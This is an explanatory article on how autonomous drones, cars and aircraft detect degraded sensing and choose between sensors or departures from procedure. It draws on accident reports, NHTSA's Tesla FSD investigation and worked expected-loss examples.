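# When autonomous systems should depart from standard procedures under degraded sensing

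## Procedures, sensors and what counts as a departure

Autonomous vehicles, aircraft, ships and weapons follow standard operating procedures, which are written instructions for how to do a task, including which sensor to rely on. The people who write these procedures nearly always assume that the sensors will work, but fog, smoke, ice or a jammed signal can make that assumption false. The system can then keep following the procedure, switch to another sensor, ask a person, stop, or do something the procedure does not allow. Researchers have given less attention to choosing among these responses than to building better sensors. According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving in bad weather, most work treats the weather "as a sensing problem" and leaves its effect on decisions "largely underexplored".

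### A drone, a landing pad and smoke

Suppose a medical drone carrying blood has to land on a hospital pad. Its procedure requires it to confirm with the visual camera that the landing zone is empty before descending. Smoke from a nearby fire has drifted over the pad, and the visual camera shows only a grey blur. The drone also has a thermal camera, which registers heat instead of visible light and still gives a usable picture of the pad. The procedure doesn't mention using the thermal camera for this check. The drone has enough battery to hover for a while but not to fly home.

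The case is invented, but its parts exist. Ukraine's government has approved a trial of medical drones, and the first operator's aircraft can land on hospital pads, as Babel reports in *Ліки, донорські органи й зразки крові доставлятимуть дронами*. Other operators avoid landing. At Cleveland Clinic, Zipline's delivery aircraft stay up to 300 feet above the ground and lower a pod on a tether, according to DRONELIFE (2026). Something still has to inspect the ground before the package touches it, and Scientific American describes a Zipline pod with two infrared cameras for depth perception and a colour camera to find its target.

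The "confirm" step also requires a good deal of software. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) describes one way to do it for an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. From about 50 metres up, one program picks candidate areas from the camera image and ranks them. A second program, the monitor, checks them in order, starting with the best, until one passes or none remain. The monitor sometimes rejects a good site, and the monitor in a similar system, described in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), missed many areas that contained roads. The hospital drone's check can therefore go wrong even in clear air, but it has the advantage of having been tested.

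### What procedures are for, and what their writers take for granted

The most important function of a procedure is probably to store the results of tests. Drone delivery doesn't have decades of safety protocols to draw on, so Amazon, by its own account, borrowed from ARP4761 (a standard for assessing aircraft safety), car testing, and military safety standards. An aircraft that follows the resulting procedures benefits from lessons already learned in those fields.

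In the hospital case, the drone has no record of why the line specifies the visual camera. The designers may never have tried the thermal camera for this job, or they may have tried it and found that it failed to detect people standing on warm concrete. The drone cannot determine which is true while it is in the smoke, and that is a strong argument for following the line as written.

Procedures also make behaviour predictable, which lets outsiders check it in advance. Before allowing Amazon's MK30 drone to fly from 22 sites in Texas, the US aviation regulator had to assess the noise and the effect on wildlife of up to 1,000 flights a day from each site. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026) rests on a written flight profile with a predefined route, a typical cruising height between about 180 and 377 feet, and a package drop from about 13 feet. If the drones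 did not follow this profile, the assessment would no longer describe how they fly. Similarly, hospital staff can cross the pad because they know that the drone will not descend until it has checked for them.

Gaps in a procedure are harder to see. An undated delivery manual under the name of DroneUp, a drone delivery firm, has the remote pilot compare the altitude from a laser rangefinder with the programmed altitude and adjust the drone's height if the two disagree. This is sensible as long as the rangefinder is right, but altitude sensors can be wrong. Amazon found that dust could, in extremely rare cases, give its MK30 drone a false altitude reading. The company paused its whole fleet while it made changes, for more than two months according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. Amazon says the problem never caused a safety event in service. FLYING also mentions earlier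 reports of crashes at the company's test facilities, with rain among the causes. If dust gives the rangefinder a false reading, a pilot who follows the DroneUp procedure will move the drone to the wrong height.

The same assumption can be built into the machine's design. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) describes the traditional arrangement in self-driving cars, where cameras, radar and lidar all feed one shared picture of the road. This works while every sensor works. If there is mud on the front camera, the software has to interpret the road from an incomplete picture, though its designers counted on all three inputs. Weast, writing for Intel, argues instead for two independent sets of sensors that can each drive the car alone, but one can accept his description of the weakness without accepting this remedy.

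Sensing is degraded when the information reaching the system is less reliable or less complete than its procedure assumes.

### What degrades each sensor

A sensing modality is a kind of sensor defined by what it measures. Cameras, thermal cameras, lidar and radar all measure waves, and how they behave in air that contains particles depends largely on the size of the particles relative to the wavelength. Particles much smaller than the wavelength hardly disturb the wave, but particles of similar size scatter it.

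**Visual cameras** detect visible light (wavelengths of 0.38 to 0.7 micrometres), which smoke particles scatter strongly. *SmokeSeer* (Jain, Jong and colleagues, 2025) shows this both by calculation and in images from a fire department's drone. Cameras also fail in darkness, glare and low sun. Fog reduces the contrast that software needs to find edges, and at night it puts halos around lamps. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) distinguishes this steady loss from the effect of rain, snow and hail, which make image brightness fluctuate from moment to moment. Snow or ice on the lens can temporarily blind the camera.

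**Thermal cameras** register long-wave infrared, at 8 to 14 micrometres. Jain and colleagues found the scattering from smoke negligible at these wavelengths, which is why the hospital drone still has a picture. The picture has low resolution, low contrast and little texture, and very close to a fire the smoke itself is hot enough to show up. Thermal cameras can also miss a person who is at nearly the same temperature as the background, a problem called thermal crossover. *WiSARD* (2023), a collection of search-and-rescue images, includes a coastal scene in which a detector using thermal images missed the people on the rocks entirely, while one using visual images found them with high confidence. A thermal detector might well miss people on a sun-warmed landing pad in the same way. In another *WiSARD* scene, only the thermal detector found a partly hidden person.

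**Lidar** sends out laser pulses and times their return to build an accurate three-dimensional map by day or night. Rain, snow and fog scatter the pulses. Fog and smoke degrade lidar more than cameras or radar, according to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025). Very dark surfaces may return no echo, and another vehicle's lidar can cause false echoes (crosstalk).

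**Radar** does the same kind of ranging with radio waves, typically a few millimetres long on vehicles. Fog, smoke and dust particles are much smaller than this and barely affect the signal, but raindrops are large enough that heavy rain weakens it and sends back clutter. Reflective surroundings can produce ghost targets, echoes that seem to come from objects that aren't there. Radar is robust, but its detail is coarse. Yan and Bengtsson warn that it can merge two objects standing close together and may overlook small ones, "or even children". This is a serious limit for a drone that has to establish that a pad is empty.

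Dirt and ice settle on the sensors themselves, so particle size doesn't help against them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists contamination as a problem for lidar windows and radar covers, and camera lenses ice over just as easily. An hour of cold, wet weather can therefore disable several types of sensor at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it makes a second sensor a less dependable backup.

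Possenti and colleagues also distinguish equipment faults from the effects of bad weather. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, a fault is something abnormal in the equipment, such as dead pixels or a worn laser. Bad weather falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers equipment that works as built but isn't good enough for the conditions. The hospital drone's visual camera has no fault and would pass an electronic self-test.

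A vehicle can also lose two kinds of signal from outside. The first is satellite navigation, whose signals are so weak by the time they reach the ground that a modest transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out, which is called jamming. The second is the radio or mobile link that a drone beyond its pilot's sight needs to report what it finds and receive instructions. Operators can plan for coverage. TechRadar's *AirborneRF drone could cut London hospital courier from "hours to minutes"* describes software from BT and the firm Dimetor that combines mobile coverage with population data to assess routes before flight. But a coverage map made before take-off is only a forecast, and if the link drops over the smoky pad, the drone can no longer get instructions from a person.

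Sensors can work properly while the information they are meant to detect is missing from the environment. When traffic lights lose power, a self-driving car's cameras clearly show an unlit signal. Snow over lane markings has much the same effect, and a second camera would not help in either case.

### Exceptions, fallbacks, departures and refusals

Suppose the hospital drone's procedure also included an instruction to use the thermal camera if smoke obscures the visual camera. Landing on the thermal picture would then be following the procedure. Such an instruction is a **written exception**, a different action that the procedure itself prescribes for stated conditions. Real procedures have such exceptions. The FAA writes that Amazon's MK30 drone would touch the ground only at its base, "except during safe contingent landings". Ukraine's planned rules for air-raid alerts include landing at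 a reserve pad. Yan and Bengtsson suggest that a railway could switch to a "functionally degraded mode", in which trains run more slowly, when the weather is too poor for reliable obstacle detection.

A **fallback** is what a system does when it can no longer perform its task as designed. The idea comes mostly from road vehicles. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy, lists two triggers, a relevant system failure and a breach of the operational design domain. That domain is the set of conditions, such as weather, roads and speed, in which a system is designed to work. If the designers left dense smoke out of the drone's domain, the smoke over the pad ends normal operation even if nothing has broken.

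An automated car's fallback is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. A 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society calls the term ambiguous, and the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) notes that the standard definition gives no test for whether a stop is acceptable. The consortium prefers parking out of traffic but accepts a controlled stop in the lane when nothing better is possible, for instance on a flooded road or when several redundant sensors contradict one another.

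Aircraft fit this scheme badly because a drone in the air has nowhere to stop. The nearest equivalent is the MK30's contingent landing. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* explains that the drone scans its surroundings with an onboard perception system to find a clear spot. If smoke has degraded that perception, it impairs the landing as well as the delivery. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024) distinguishes driving from falling back more generally, since a system that can do one cannot necessarily do the other.

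Written exceptions and fallbacks overlap. The contingent landing is both, because the flight procedure provides for it and it means abandoning the delivery. Running the train slowly is only an exception, because the journey continues. In both cases, somebody chose the response in advance.

A **departure** is an action that neither the procedure nor any of its written exceptions allows. As the hospital procedure stands, landing on the thermal picture alone is a departure, even though the aircraft would move exactly as it would under the extra line. Identifying a departure therefore requires the text of the procedure, not just video of the flight. A sensible deviation from habit is not always a departure. Weast gives the example of a car that has a green light while another driver runs the red. It supports his point that perfect rule-following can end in an avoidable crash, but braking there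 breaks no rule, because a green light permits the car to go without requiring it to. Likewise, the drone may consult its thermal camera at any time, and it departs from the procedure only when it descends without the visual confirmation.

**Refusing a command** is different from departing from a procedure. A procedure is written in advance by people who could not see this pad or this smoke, while a command comes from a person responding to the current situation, perhaps with information the drone lacks. If the operator radios "hold" and the drone lands anyway, it has overridden that person's judgement, even if the procedure permitted the landing. A person can still correct a drone that departs from its procedure but obeys "hold". Obeying a command is also different from fallback, though the two can look identical to an observer. When a passenger in a robotaxi presses the emergency stop and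 the car halts, the consortium does not count this as fallback, because the car has done what a person told it to do.

### What the designer has to settle

For the hospital drone, a designer has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How does the drone recognise that its visual camera has stopped giving useful information, when the camera itself is in working order?
2. Given how often each camera errs, and what each kind of error costs, which one should it rely on?
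3. Should it then land, wait, ask a person, or go to a fallback, and how long can it afford to take over the choice?
4. How much discretion should it have, meaning authority to decide for itself whether to depart from the procedure?
5. How do engineers build that authority into the machine and test it, and keep it from becoming a licence to refuse commands?
6. What changes if the system carries a weapon, and the sensor has to establish who or what is in front of it?
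7. If the landing injures someone, or the blood comes too late because the drone kept to its procedure, who answers for it?

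## Detecting that the sensors have degraded

Over the smoky hospital pad, the drone's camera works but its picture is useless. Software that searches the image for people will probably find none, and "no people found" is the same output it would give over an empty pad in clear air. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the next action, treats that output as confirmation that the pad is clear, and the drone descends.

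Autonomous systems generally make decisions using a world model, a representation of their surroundings that the perception software keeps updating. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, point out that the planner has to treat this model as true because it has no other source to check it against. If a person is missing from the model, a planner that works correctly can still land an aircraft on them. Molloy and McDermid call a significant difference between the model and the real world a hazardous internal system state. Small differences are unavoidable because signals take time to arrive and every sensor has limited resolution.

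**Degradation detection** is how a system recognises that its own sensing has become unreliable. This requires evidence that the planner doesn't have, such as the state of the hardware, the laws of physics, the readings of other sensors, or a record of what the software's training images looked like.

### Checks on a single sensor

The simplest check is a hardware self-test. The electronics measure voltages and temperatures, count frames to check that the picture hasn't frozen, and look for dead pixels. This catches a cut cable or a broken camera. But Molloy and McDermid write that total camera failure is now rather rare, while intermittent failures are less well controlled and faults in the analogue electronics are hard for software to identify during operation. A self-test also misses smoke, because the camera records it accurately.

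A second kind of check compares the reading with the prediction of a physical model. Suppose the drone is descending at 1 metre per second and measures its altitude ten times a second. If the last reading was 30.0 metres, the next should be about 29.9, but a cloud of dust produces a reading of 26.0. The software divides the difference, 3.9 metres, by the sensor's normal scatter, say 0.2 metres. The result is almost 20, so the software rejects the reading.

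Comparing a sensor's readings with a model's predictions works well for detecting sudden jumps but badly for slow drift. Most such models use recent readings to correct their predictions, so when a sensor drifts by a centimetre at a time, the predictions drift too.

Cameras are harder to check this way because nobody can predict what a picture of an unfamiliar place should contain. The hospital pad is an exception if it has a painted H. A designer could make the drone look for the H before it looks for people. If it can't find the H at the expected size and contrast, the software should treat "no people found" as no information. Finding the H would still not prove that the camera could pick out someone in a grey coat on grey concrete, but it would rule out the worst case, in which the camera can't see the pad at all.

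### Disagreement and voting

If two sensors that measure the same thing disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Sensors of different types can also disagree when neither is faulty. For example, a thermal camera may detect a warm drain cover that the visual camera correctly doesn't flag. Engineers therefore have to decide how much disagreement is normal before they can treat anything beyond that as a warning.

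With three sensors of the same kind, the system can vote by discarding the reading that differs from the other two or by using the middle value. Voting identifies a single bad sensor without a model of the world, and aircraft have relied on it for decades.

The benefit of voting depends on the sensors failing independently. If each of three sensors is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about 0.03% of the time. But if a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as ice, that cause makes all three fail together 0.1% of the time. The total risk of a wrong majority then rises to about 0.12%, four times as high. Adding a fourth or fifth identical sensor reduces only the independent part of the risk, so common-cause failure, a major concern in safety engineering, eventually accounts for nearly all of what remains.

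The loss of XL Airways Germany flight 888T shows that voting can also cause harm. The Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan on 27 November 2008 for a check flight at the end of its lease. An A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow and measure the angle at which air meets the wing. The wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight computers use the sensors to stop the pilots from reaching the stall angle.

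According to the 2010 accident report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation office, workers had rinsed the aircraft with water before repainting it, without following the maintenance procedure that would have protected the sensors. Water got into two of the sensors and froze during the flight, leaving both stuck at almost the same angle. The third still worked, but the flight computers rejected its correct reading because it differed from the other two.

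The crew then decided to demonstrate the stall protection at about 3,000 feet. They let the aircraft slow down and waited for the computers to intervene, but the computers couldn't because two frozen vanes still indicated a safe angle. The aircraft stalled, the crew lost control during the recovery, and all seven people on board died. The stall warning did sound, from which the BEA inferred that at least one sensor was working, but the voting logic had discarded the correct data.

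The BEA attributed the loss of control to an improvised demonstration as well as to the sensors, and noted that the crew had disregarded speeds given in their written programme of checks. Those speeds amounted to a physical model on paper, and if the pilots had compared their airspeed with them, they would have stopped before the stall, even without knowing about the ice. A computer could have made a similar comparison. As an aircraft slows in level flight, its angle of attack has to increase, so a vane that doesn't move while the speed drops is probably stuck, no matter how many other vanes give the same reading.

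### Detection without a correct response

A check of that sort did work on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of oncoming air. This was another common-cause failure, so voting alone might have accepted the false speeds. But the flight computers also monitored how fast the middle value changed. According to the BEA's interim reports, the computers detected a fall of more than 30 knots within one second, which is faster than an airliner in cruise can slow down.

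The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. Within about fifteen seconds, one of the pilots remarked that they had lost the speeds. So both the aircraft's systems and a pilot had detected the problem, and the false readings lasted only about a minute. The airline also had a written exception for this condition, an unreliable-airspeed procedure based on holding a set pitch and thrust.

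The crew never applied the procedure for loss of airspeed readings. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and stalled, and it fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA's final report in 2012 listed several reasons why the crew failed to connect the loss of speeds with the right procedure. One was that the cockpit had no clear display of the airspeed inconsistency that the computers had detected. The pilots saw the consequences of the detection, such as the disconnected autopilot, and had to work out the cause themselves.

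Another rule for handling bad data made things worse. When measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down late in the fall, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, as if he had just caused the stall. The rule is reasonable for an aircraft on the ground, where the vanes have too little airflow to work. Its designers seem not to have expected a fully stalled aircraft to register less than 60 knots in the air.

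Molloy and McDermid cite flight 447 as a failure of interpretation, and add that drivers who supervise automated cars get far less training than airline pilots. A degradation alert in a car therefore has to be much easier to understand than one in an airliner.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Cars and drones mostly interpret camera images with neural networks, which learn from examples and give an answer for any picture, including pictures unlike anything in their training. The network usually attaches a confidence to its answer, such as 93% for a pedestrian. An alarm triggered by low confidence can miss degraded sensing because, as Molloy and McDermid note, these models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in training. For example, a network can misinterpret a foggy image with high confidence.

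Engineers have tried to work around this in two main ways. One is to measure how unusual each image is. The software records the network's internal activity for the training images, then calculates how far the activity for each new image lies from that record. It might raise an alarm if the new image is further away than 99% of the training images were. The great advantage of this method is that it can catch conditions no one thought of in advance.

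But an alarm that detects unusual images doesn't always detect unreliable ones. A carnival float can set it off even when the camera sees the float clearly. And if engineers add thousands of foggy images to the training set, fog stops being unusual and the alarm stays silent, even though the camera still can't see a pedestrian 80 metres away.

The other way is to train a second network to recognise fog, glare, dust and so on directly. It can learn that fog degrades the images no matter how common fog is in the training data. It will probably miss any condition that nobody labelled, and it is subject to the weaknesses of the camera whose images it examines. Tesla's system appears to work this way, judging by questions the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has asked the company about it.

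### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver watches and is ready to take over. It relies only on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to cars as a software update. The cameras have different viewpoints, but because they are all the same type of sensor, low sun or dust can affect them together, and the car has no radar to check them against.

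NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. It upgraded this to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, by which time it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), gives the reasons for the upgrade. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

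The second stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have a problem, up from about 2.4 million. NHTSA will also look at six more recent incidents that may be related. It is also concerned about the updated version of the detector. Tesla began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. When it upgraded the investigation, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

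Nine crashes can't establish how often the detector fails, because investigators have no comparable count of the times when FSD recognised fog and the driver took over safely. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that, in ordinary conditions such as glare, the detector has repeatedly missed the problem or reported it too late to be of use.

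Tesla's main technical answer is "direct photon counting", which it described in an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The phrase seems to mean that the neural network receives the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could plausibly help with glare, since processing can wash out contrast that the raw readings still contain. It is less clear how it would help with fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera.

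Tesla has also defended dropping radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than signal, and that people drive with eyes too. The first point has some merit, because a radar that reports ghost targets forces the software to decide which sensor to believe. But it concerns which sensors to drive with in good conditions, and a radar too noisy to steer by could still reveal that the cameras have missed a lorry. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks bears on the company's understanding of the limits of cameras alone.

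That demand is part of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests. Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting and the radar document. The public may never see the answers. An earlier Tesla reply in the same investigation was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

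No recall appears to have followed so far. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) has a timeline of regulatory action on Tesla that runs past mid-October 2026, and its latest entry for this investigation is the March upgrade. Tesla has continued to update the software, announcing version 15 in November. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) lists "more natural speed handling" in bad weather among the improvements. That claim is about how the car drives in bad weather, not whether it detects that its sensors have degraded.

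### How early an alarm has to come

The July letter is useful well beyond Tesla because it breaks "too late" into parts that engineers can measure. For each condition that makes FSD hand over to the driver, NHTSA wants to know the time:

1. from when the fog, glare or dust first comes into view until the system recognises it;
2. from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
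3. from first detection until any alert to the driver;
4. from the alert until the system disengages.

The request also covers what the car does with its brakes and steering before the system disengages, which conditions the system can't recognise, and the time between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash.

As a rough example, suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) towards a stopped lorry in a dust cloud, and neither the cameras nor the driver can make out the lorry until it is 60 metres away. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 64 metres to stop, so it will hit the lorry even if it brakes the instant the lorry appears. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs another 45 metres, or 109 in total, so the alert has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the lorry, while the lorry is still invisible.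 If the system takes two seconds to recognise dust, the dust has to be in view by the time the car is about 170 metres from the lorry.

The alarm must therefore respond to the dust itself. A system that waits until it loses track of an object, or until its confidence in an object drops, leaves too little time to react. NHTSA's question about braking matters because slowing early shortens the distance needed to stop. With the same numbers, if the car slows to 20 metres per second when it first detects possible dust, the driver can react and stop in about 59 metres, which is just enough.

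This assumes that the driver notices the alert and believes it. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. It has also asked whether several public statements are accurate, including Tesla's that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision, but a driver who believes those public statements will presumably be slower to react to a silent yellow message, and 1.5 seconds may be optimistic.

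### Late alarms and false alarms

A designer can make a degradation detector raise alarms earlier by lowering its threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. The miss rate is the share of moments with degraded sensing in which the detector raises no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of moments with sound sensing in which it raises one.

Because sensors work well most of the time, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Imagine that sensing is seriously degraded in 100 of 100,000 minutes of driving. A detector with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 95 of the bad minutes and raises an alarm in 999 of the good ones. Fewer than one alarm in ten is real, so drivers will learn to ignore the alarms. If the designer raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and the miss rate is 30%, about four alarms in ten are real, but the detector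 misses 30 bad minutes instead of 5.

Waiting for more evidence reduces both kinds of error, and costs time. A standard method is the cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. For each camera frame x, the software works out how much more probable that frame would be in fog than in clear air, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total that can't fall below zero:

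S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log[p(x | fog) / p(x | clear)])

The detector raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. If the frames are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least e^h frames, and the delay in detecting real fog is roughly h/D frames, where D is the average evidence that each foggy frame adds. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore delays detection by about 2.3/D more frames. In thin fog with D = 0.05, and with a camera taking 30 frames a second, the extra delay is about a second and a half, or 46 metres at the speed in the dust example. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so each adds less new evidence than the formula assumes and the true delay is longer.

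Adjusting h reduces either the delay or the false alarms but increases the other. Increasing D, for instance by adding a radar whose readings conflict with a fogged camera's, can reduce both. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the detector's threshold, its counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, and what Tesla gave up when it changed the software to reduce false braking in poor visibility. Interpreting those counts also requires knowing how Tesla tested the detector.

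How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. If a car brakes hard on a false alarm, the car behind may hit it. Slowing slightly adds only a few seconds to the trip, so a designer can set a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for handing over to the driver. The tradeoff is easier for the hospital drone, at least at first, because a false alarm makes it hover for some seconds while it checks again, whereas a miss could land it on top of someone. Its detector should be sensitive for as long as the battery has enough charge for the extra checks.

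## Choosing between sensors with different error rates

If the hospital drone detects that smoke has degraded its visual camera, it still has to decide whether to rely on the thermal camera instead. In clear air, the thermal camera makes more mistakes than the visual camera. The choice depends on how often each camera errs in the current conditions, how likely someone is to be on the pad, and how much harm each kind of error does.

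### Calculating the expected loss

Suppose the drone lands if its chosen camera shows a clear pad. If the camera shows a person, the drone aborts by diverting to a nearby reserve site that staff keep empty. The drone will land on a person if the camera misses them, and divert unnecessarily if the camera raises a false alarm. The camera's miss rate is the share of occupied pads that it shows as clear, and its false-alarm rate is the share of empty pads on which it shows a person.

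Let p be the probability that someone is on the pad before either camera has reported anything (the prior probability). The drone lands on a person only if someone is there and the camera misses them, which has probability p × miss rate. It aborts needlessly with probability (1 − p) × false-alarm rate. Multiplying each probability by the cost of the error and adding the results gives the average loss per landing attempt:

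expected loss = p × miss rate × cost of landing on a person + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a needless abort

All the numbers for the drone are invented. A person is on the pad 5% of the time. Landing on a person has a loss of 1,000, a needless abort has a loss of 10, and a correct abort has a loss of zero. For the visual camera in clear air, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 0.03 × 10, or about 1.29.

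| Choice | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual camera, clear air | 2% | 3% | 1.29 |
| Thermal camera, clear air | 8% | 10% | 4.95 |
| Visual camera, smoke | 40% | 5% | 20.48 |
| Thermal camera, smoke | 10% | 15% | 6.43 |
| Always abort | – | – | 9.50 |

The visual camera, which the procedure specifies, is the right choice in clear air, where relying on the thermal camera would lead to almost four times the loss. In smoke, the visual camera is the worst choice in the table, and relying on it would lead to more than twice the loss of diverting every time without looking.

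Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. With these costs, landing is better than aborting only if the probability that someone is on the pad is below about 1%. In smoke, a thermal image showing no one reduces that probability from 5% to 0.6%, which is low enough to land. A visual image showing no one reduces it only to 2.2%, so the drone shouldn't land on that evidence.

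The case for landing based on the thermal image is fairly fragile. The drone should abort if the thermal camera's true miss rate in smoke is above about 16%, or if people are on the pad more than about 8% of the time. A fire near a hospital could easily raise the second figure by sending people outdoors. The drone should also abort if landing on a person is more than about 160 times as bad as a needless abort, instead of 100 times. Many people would put the ratio far higher than that for an ordinary delivery, but perhaps not if a patient will die without the blood.

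### When the drone only suspects smoke

Degradation detectors are fallible, so the drone will usually have only a probability of smoke. If it switches to the thermal camera and the air is clear, it loses an extra 3.67 on average. If it keeps the visual camera and there is smoke, it loses an extra 14.05. Switching therefore has the lower expected loss when the probability of smoke exceeds 3.67 / (3.67 + 14.05), or about 21%.

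The alarm therefore has to be right often enough to justify switching cameras. In the earlier driving example, the sensitive detector's alarms were real about 9% of the time. That wouldn't justify a switch, though it could justify a smaller step, such as hovering for another look. The stricter detector's alarms were real about 41% of the time, which is enough to justify switching.

### Requiring both cameras to agree

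The drone could also use both cameras and land only if both show a clear pad. If their errors in smoke are independent, both miss a person 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of the time. The false-alarm rate rises to about 19%, because either camera can stop the landing. The expected loss is 3.83, compared with 6.43 for the thermal camera alone.

But suppose the visual camera also misses everyone the thermal camera misses, for instance because those people are lying partly under a blanket. The joint miss rate is then still 10%, but the visual camera still adds false alarms, so the expected loss is 6.83, slightly higher than with the thermal camera alone.

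Weast's argument for two separate sensing channels assumes that they fail independently. He supposes that each channel fails with a probability of 2 in 100,000, roughly his figure for a human driver's chance of causing an injury accident in an hour. Two independent channels then fail together with a probability of 4 in 10 billion. As with the voting sensors, common causes make joint failure much more likely. If just 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, the joint probability is about 500 times higher. A designer can't work out the joint miss rate from the two separate rates, so someone has to record the same scenes with both sensors and count the people whom both miss.

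If the errors are independent, the drone could also require agreement all the time, without knowing whether there is smoke. In clear air, requiring agreement would then give a loss of about 1.29, the same as using the visual camera alone, because the extra needless aborts offset the extra safety.

Software can weight each sensor by the current quality of its image, which is less crude than relying on agreement between sensors. *TriNetra* (2026), a surveillance system with visual and thermal cameras, sets the weight by scoring each thermal image for properties such as contrast, sharpness and alignment with the visual image. In a test with corrupted thermal images, this method scored 43.6% on a standard measure of detection accuracy, compared with 38.4% for a fixed weight and 29.2% for using the thermal images in full. Ignoring them scored lowest, at 25.0%, so even the corrupted images were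 useful.

### Measured performance in fog, rain and smoke

Most published tests of these sensors report average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding many objects with few false alarms. AP covers a range of detection thresholds, so it can't go directly into the loss formula, but it allows rough comparisons.

One of the most useful datasets is K-Radar, which has about 35,000 frames of radar, lidar and camera data from roads in varied weather. Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026), in *RADE-Net*, used it to compare their own radar-only detector with published systems. These are the AP scores for detecting cars:

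| Sensors (system) | Normal weather | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | 81.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| Camera and lidar (MixedFusion) | 84.5 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 44.9 |
| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
| Radar (RADE-Net) | 60.7 | 85.4 | 55.4 | 67.6 |

Lidar is the better sensor in normal weather but loses much of its accuracy in fog and snow, where radar holds up much better. Adding a camera to lidar helps only a little in fog, presumably because both sensors depend on light of similar wavelengths. Infineon, which makes radar chips, supported the research. The scoring is also lenient about position. RADE-Net's overall score is 64.1 when the predicted box has to overlap the real car by 30%, but 39.0 when the overlap has to be 50%.

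The same radar system is almost useless for detecting people. Across all weather conditions, its AP was 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute this to weak radar reflections, interference from larger objects, and too few examples in the dataset. Radar may therefore not help a drone find a nurse in fog, even if it can detect a car.

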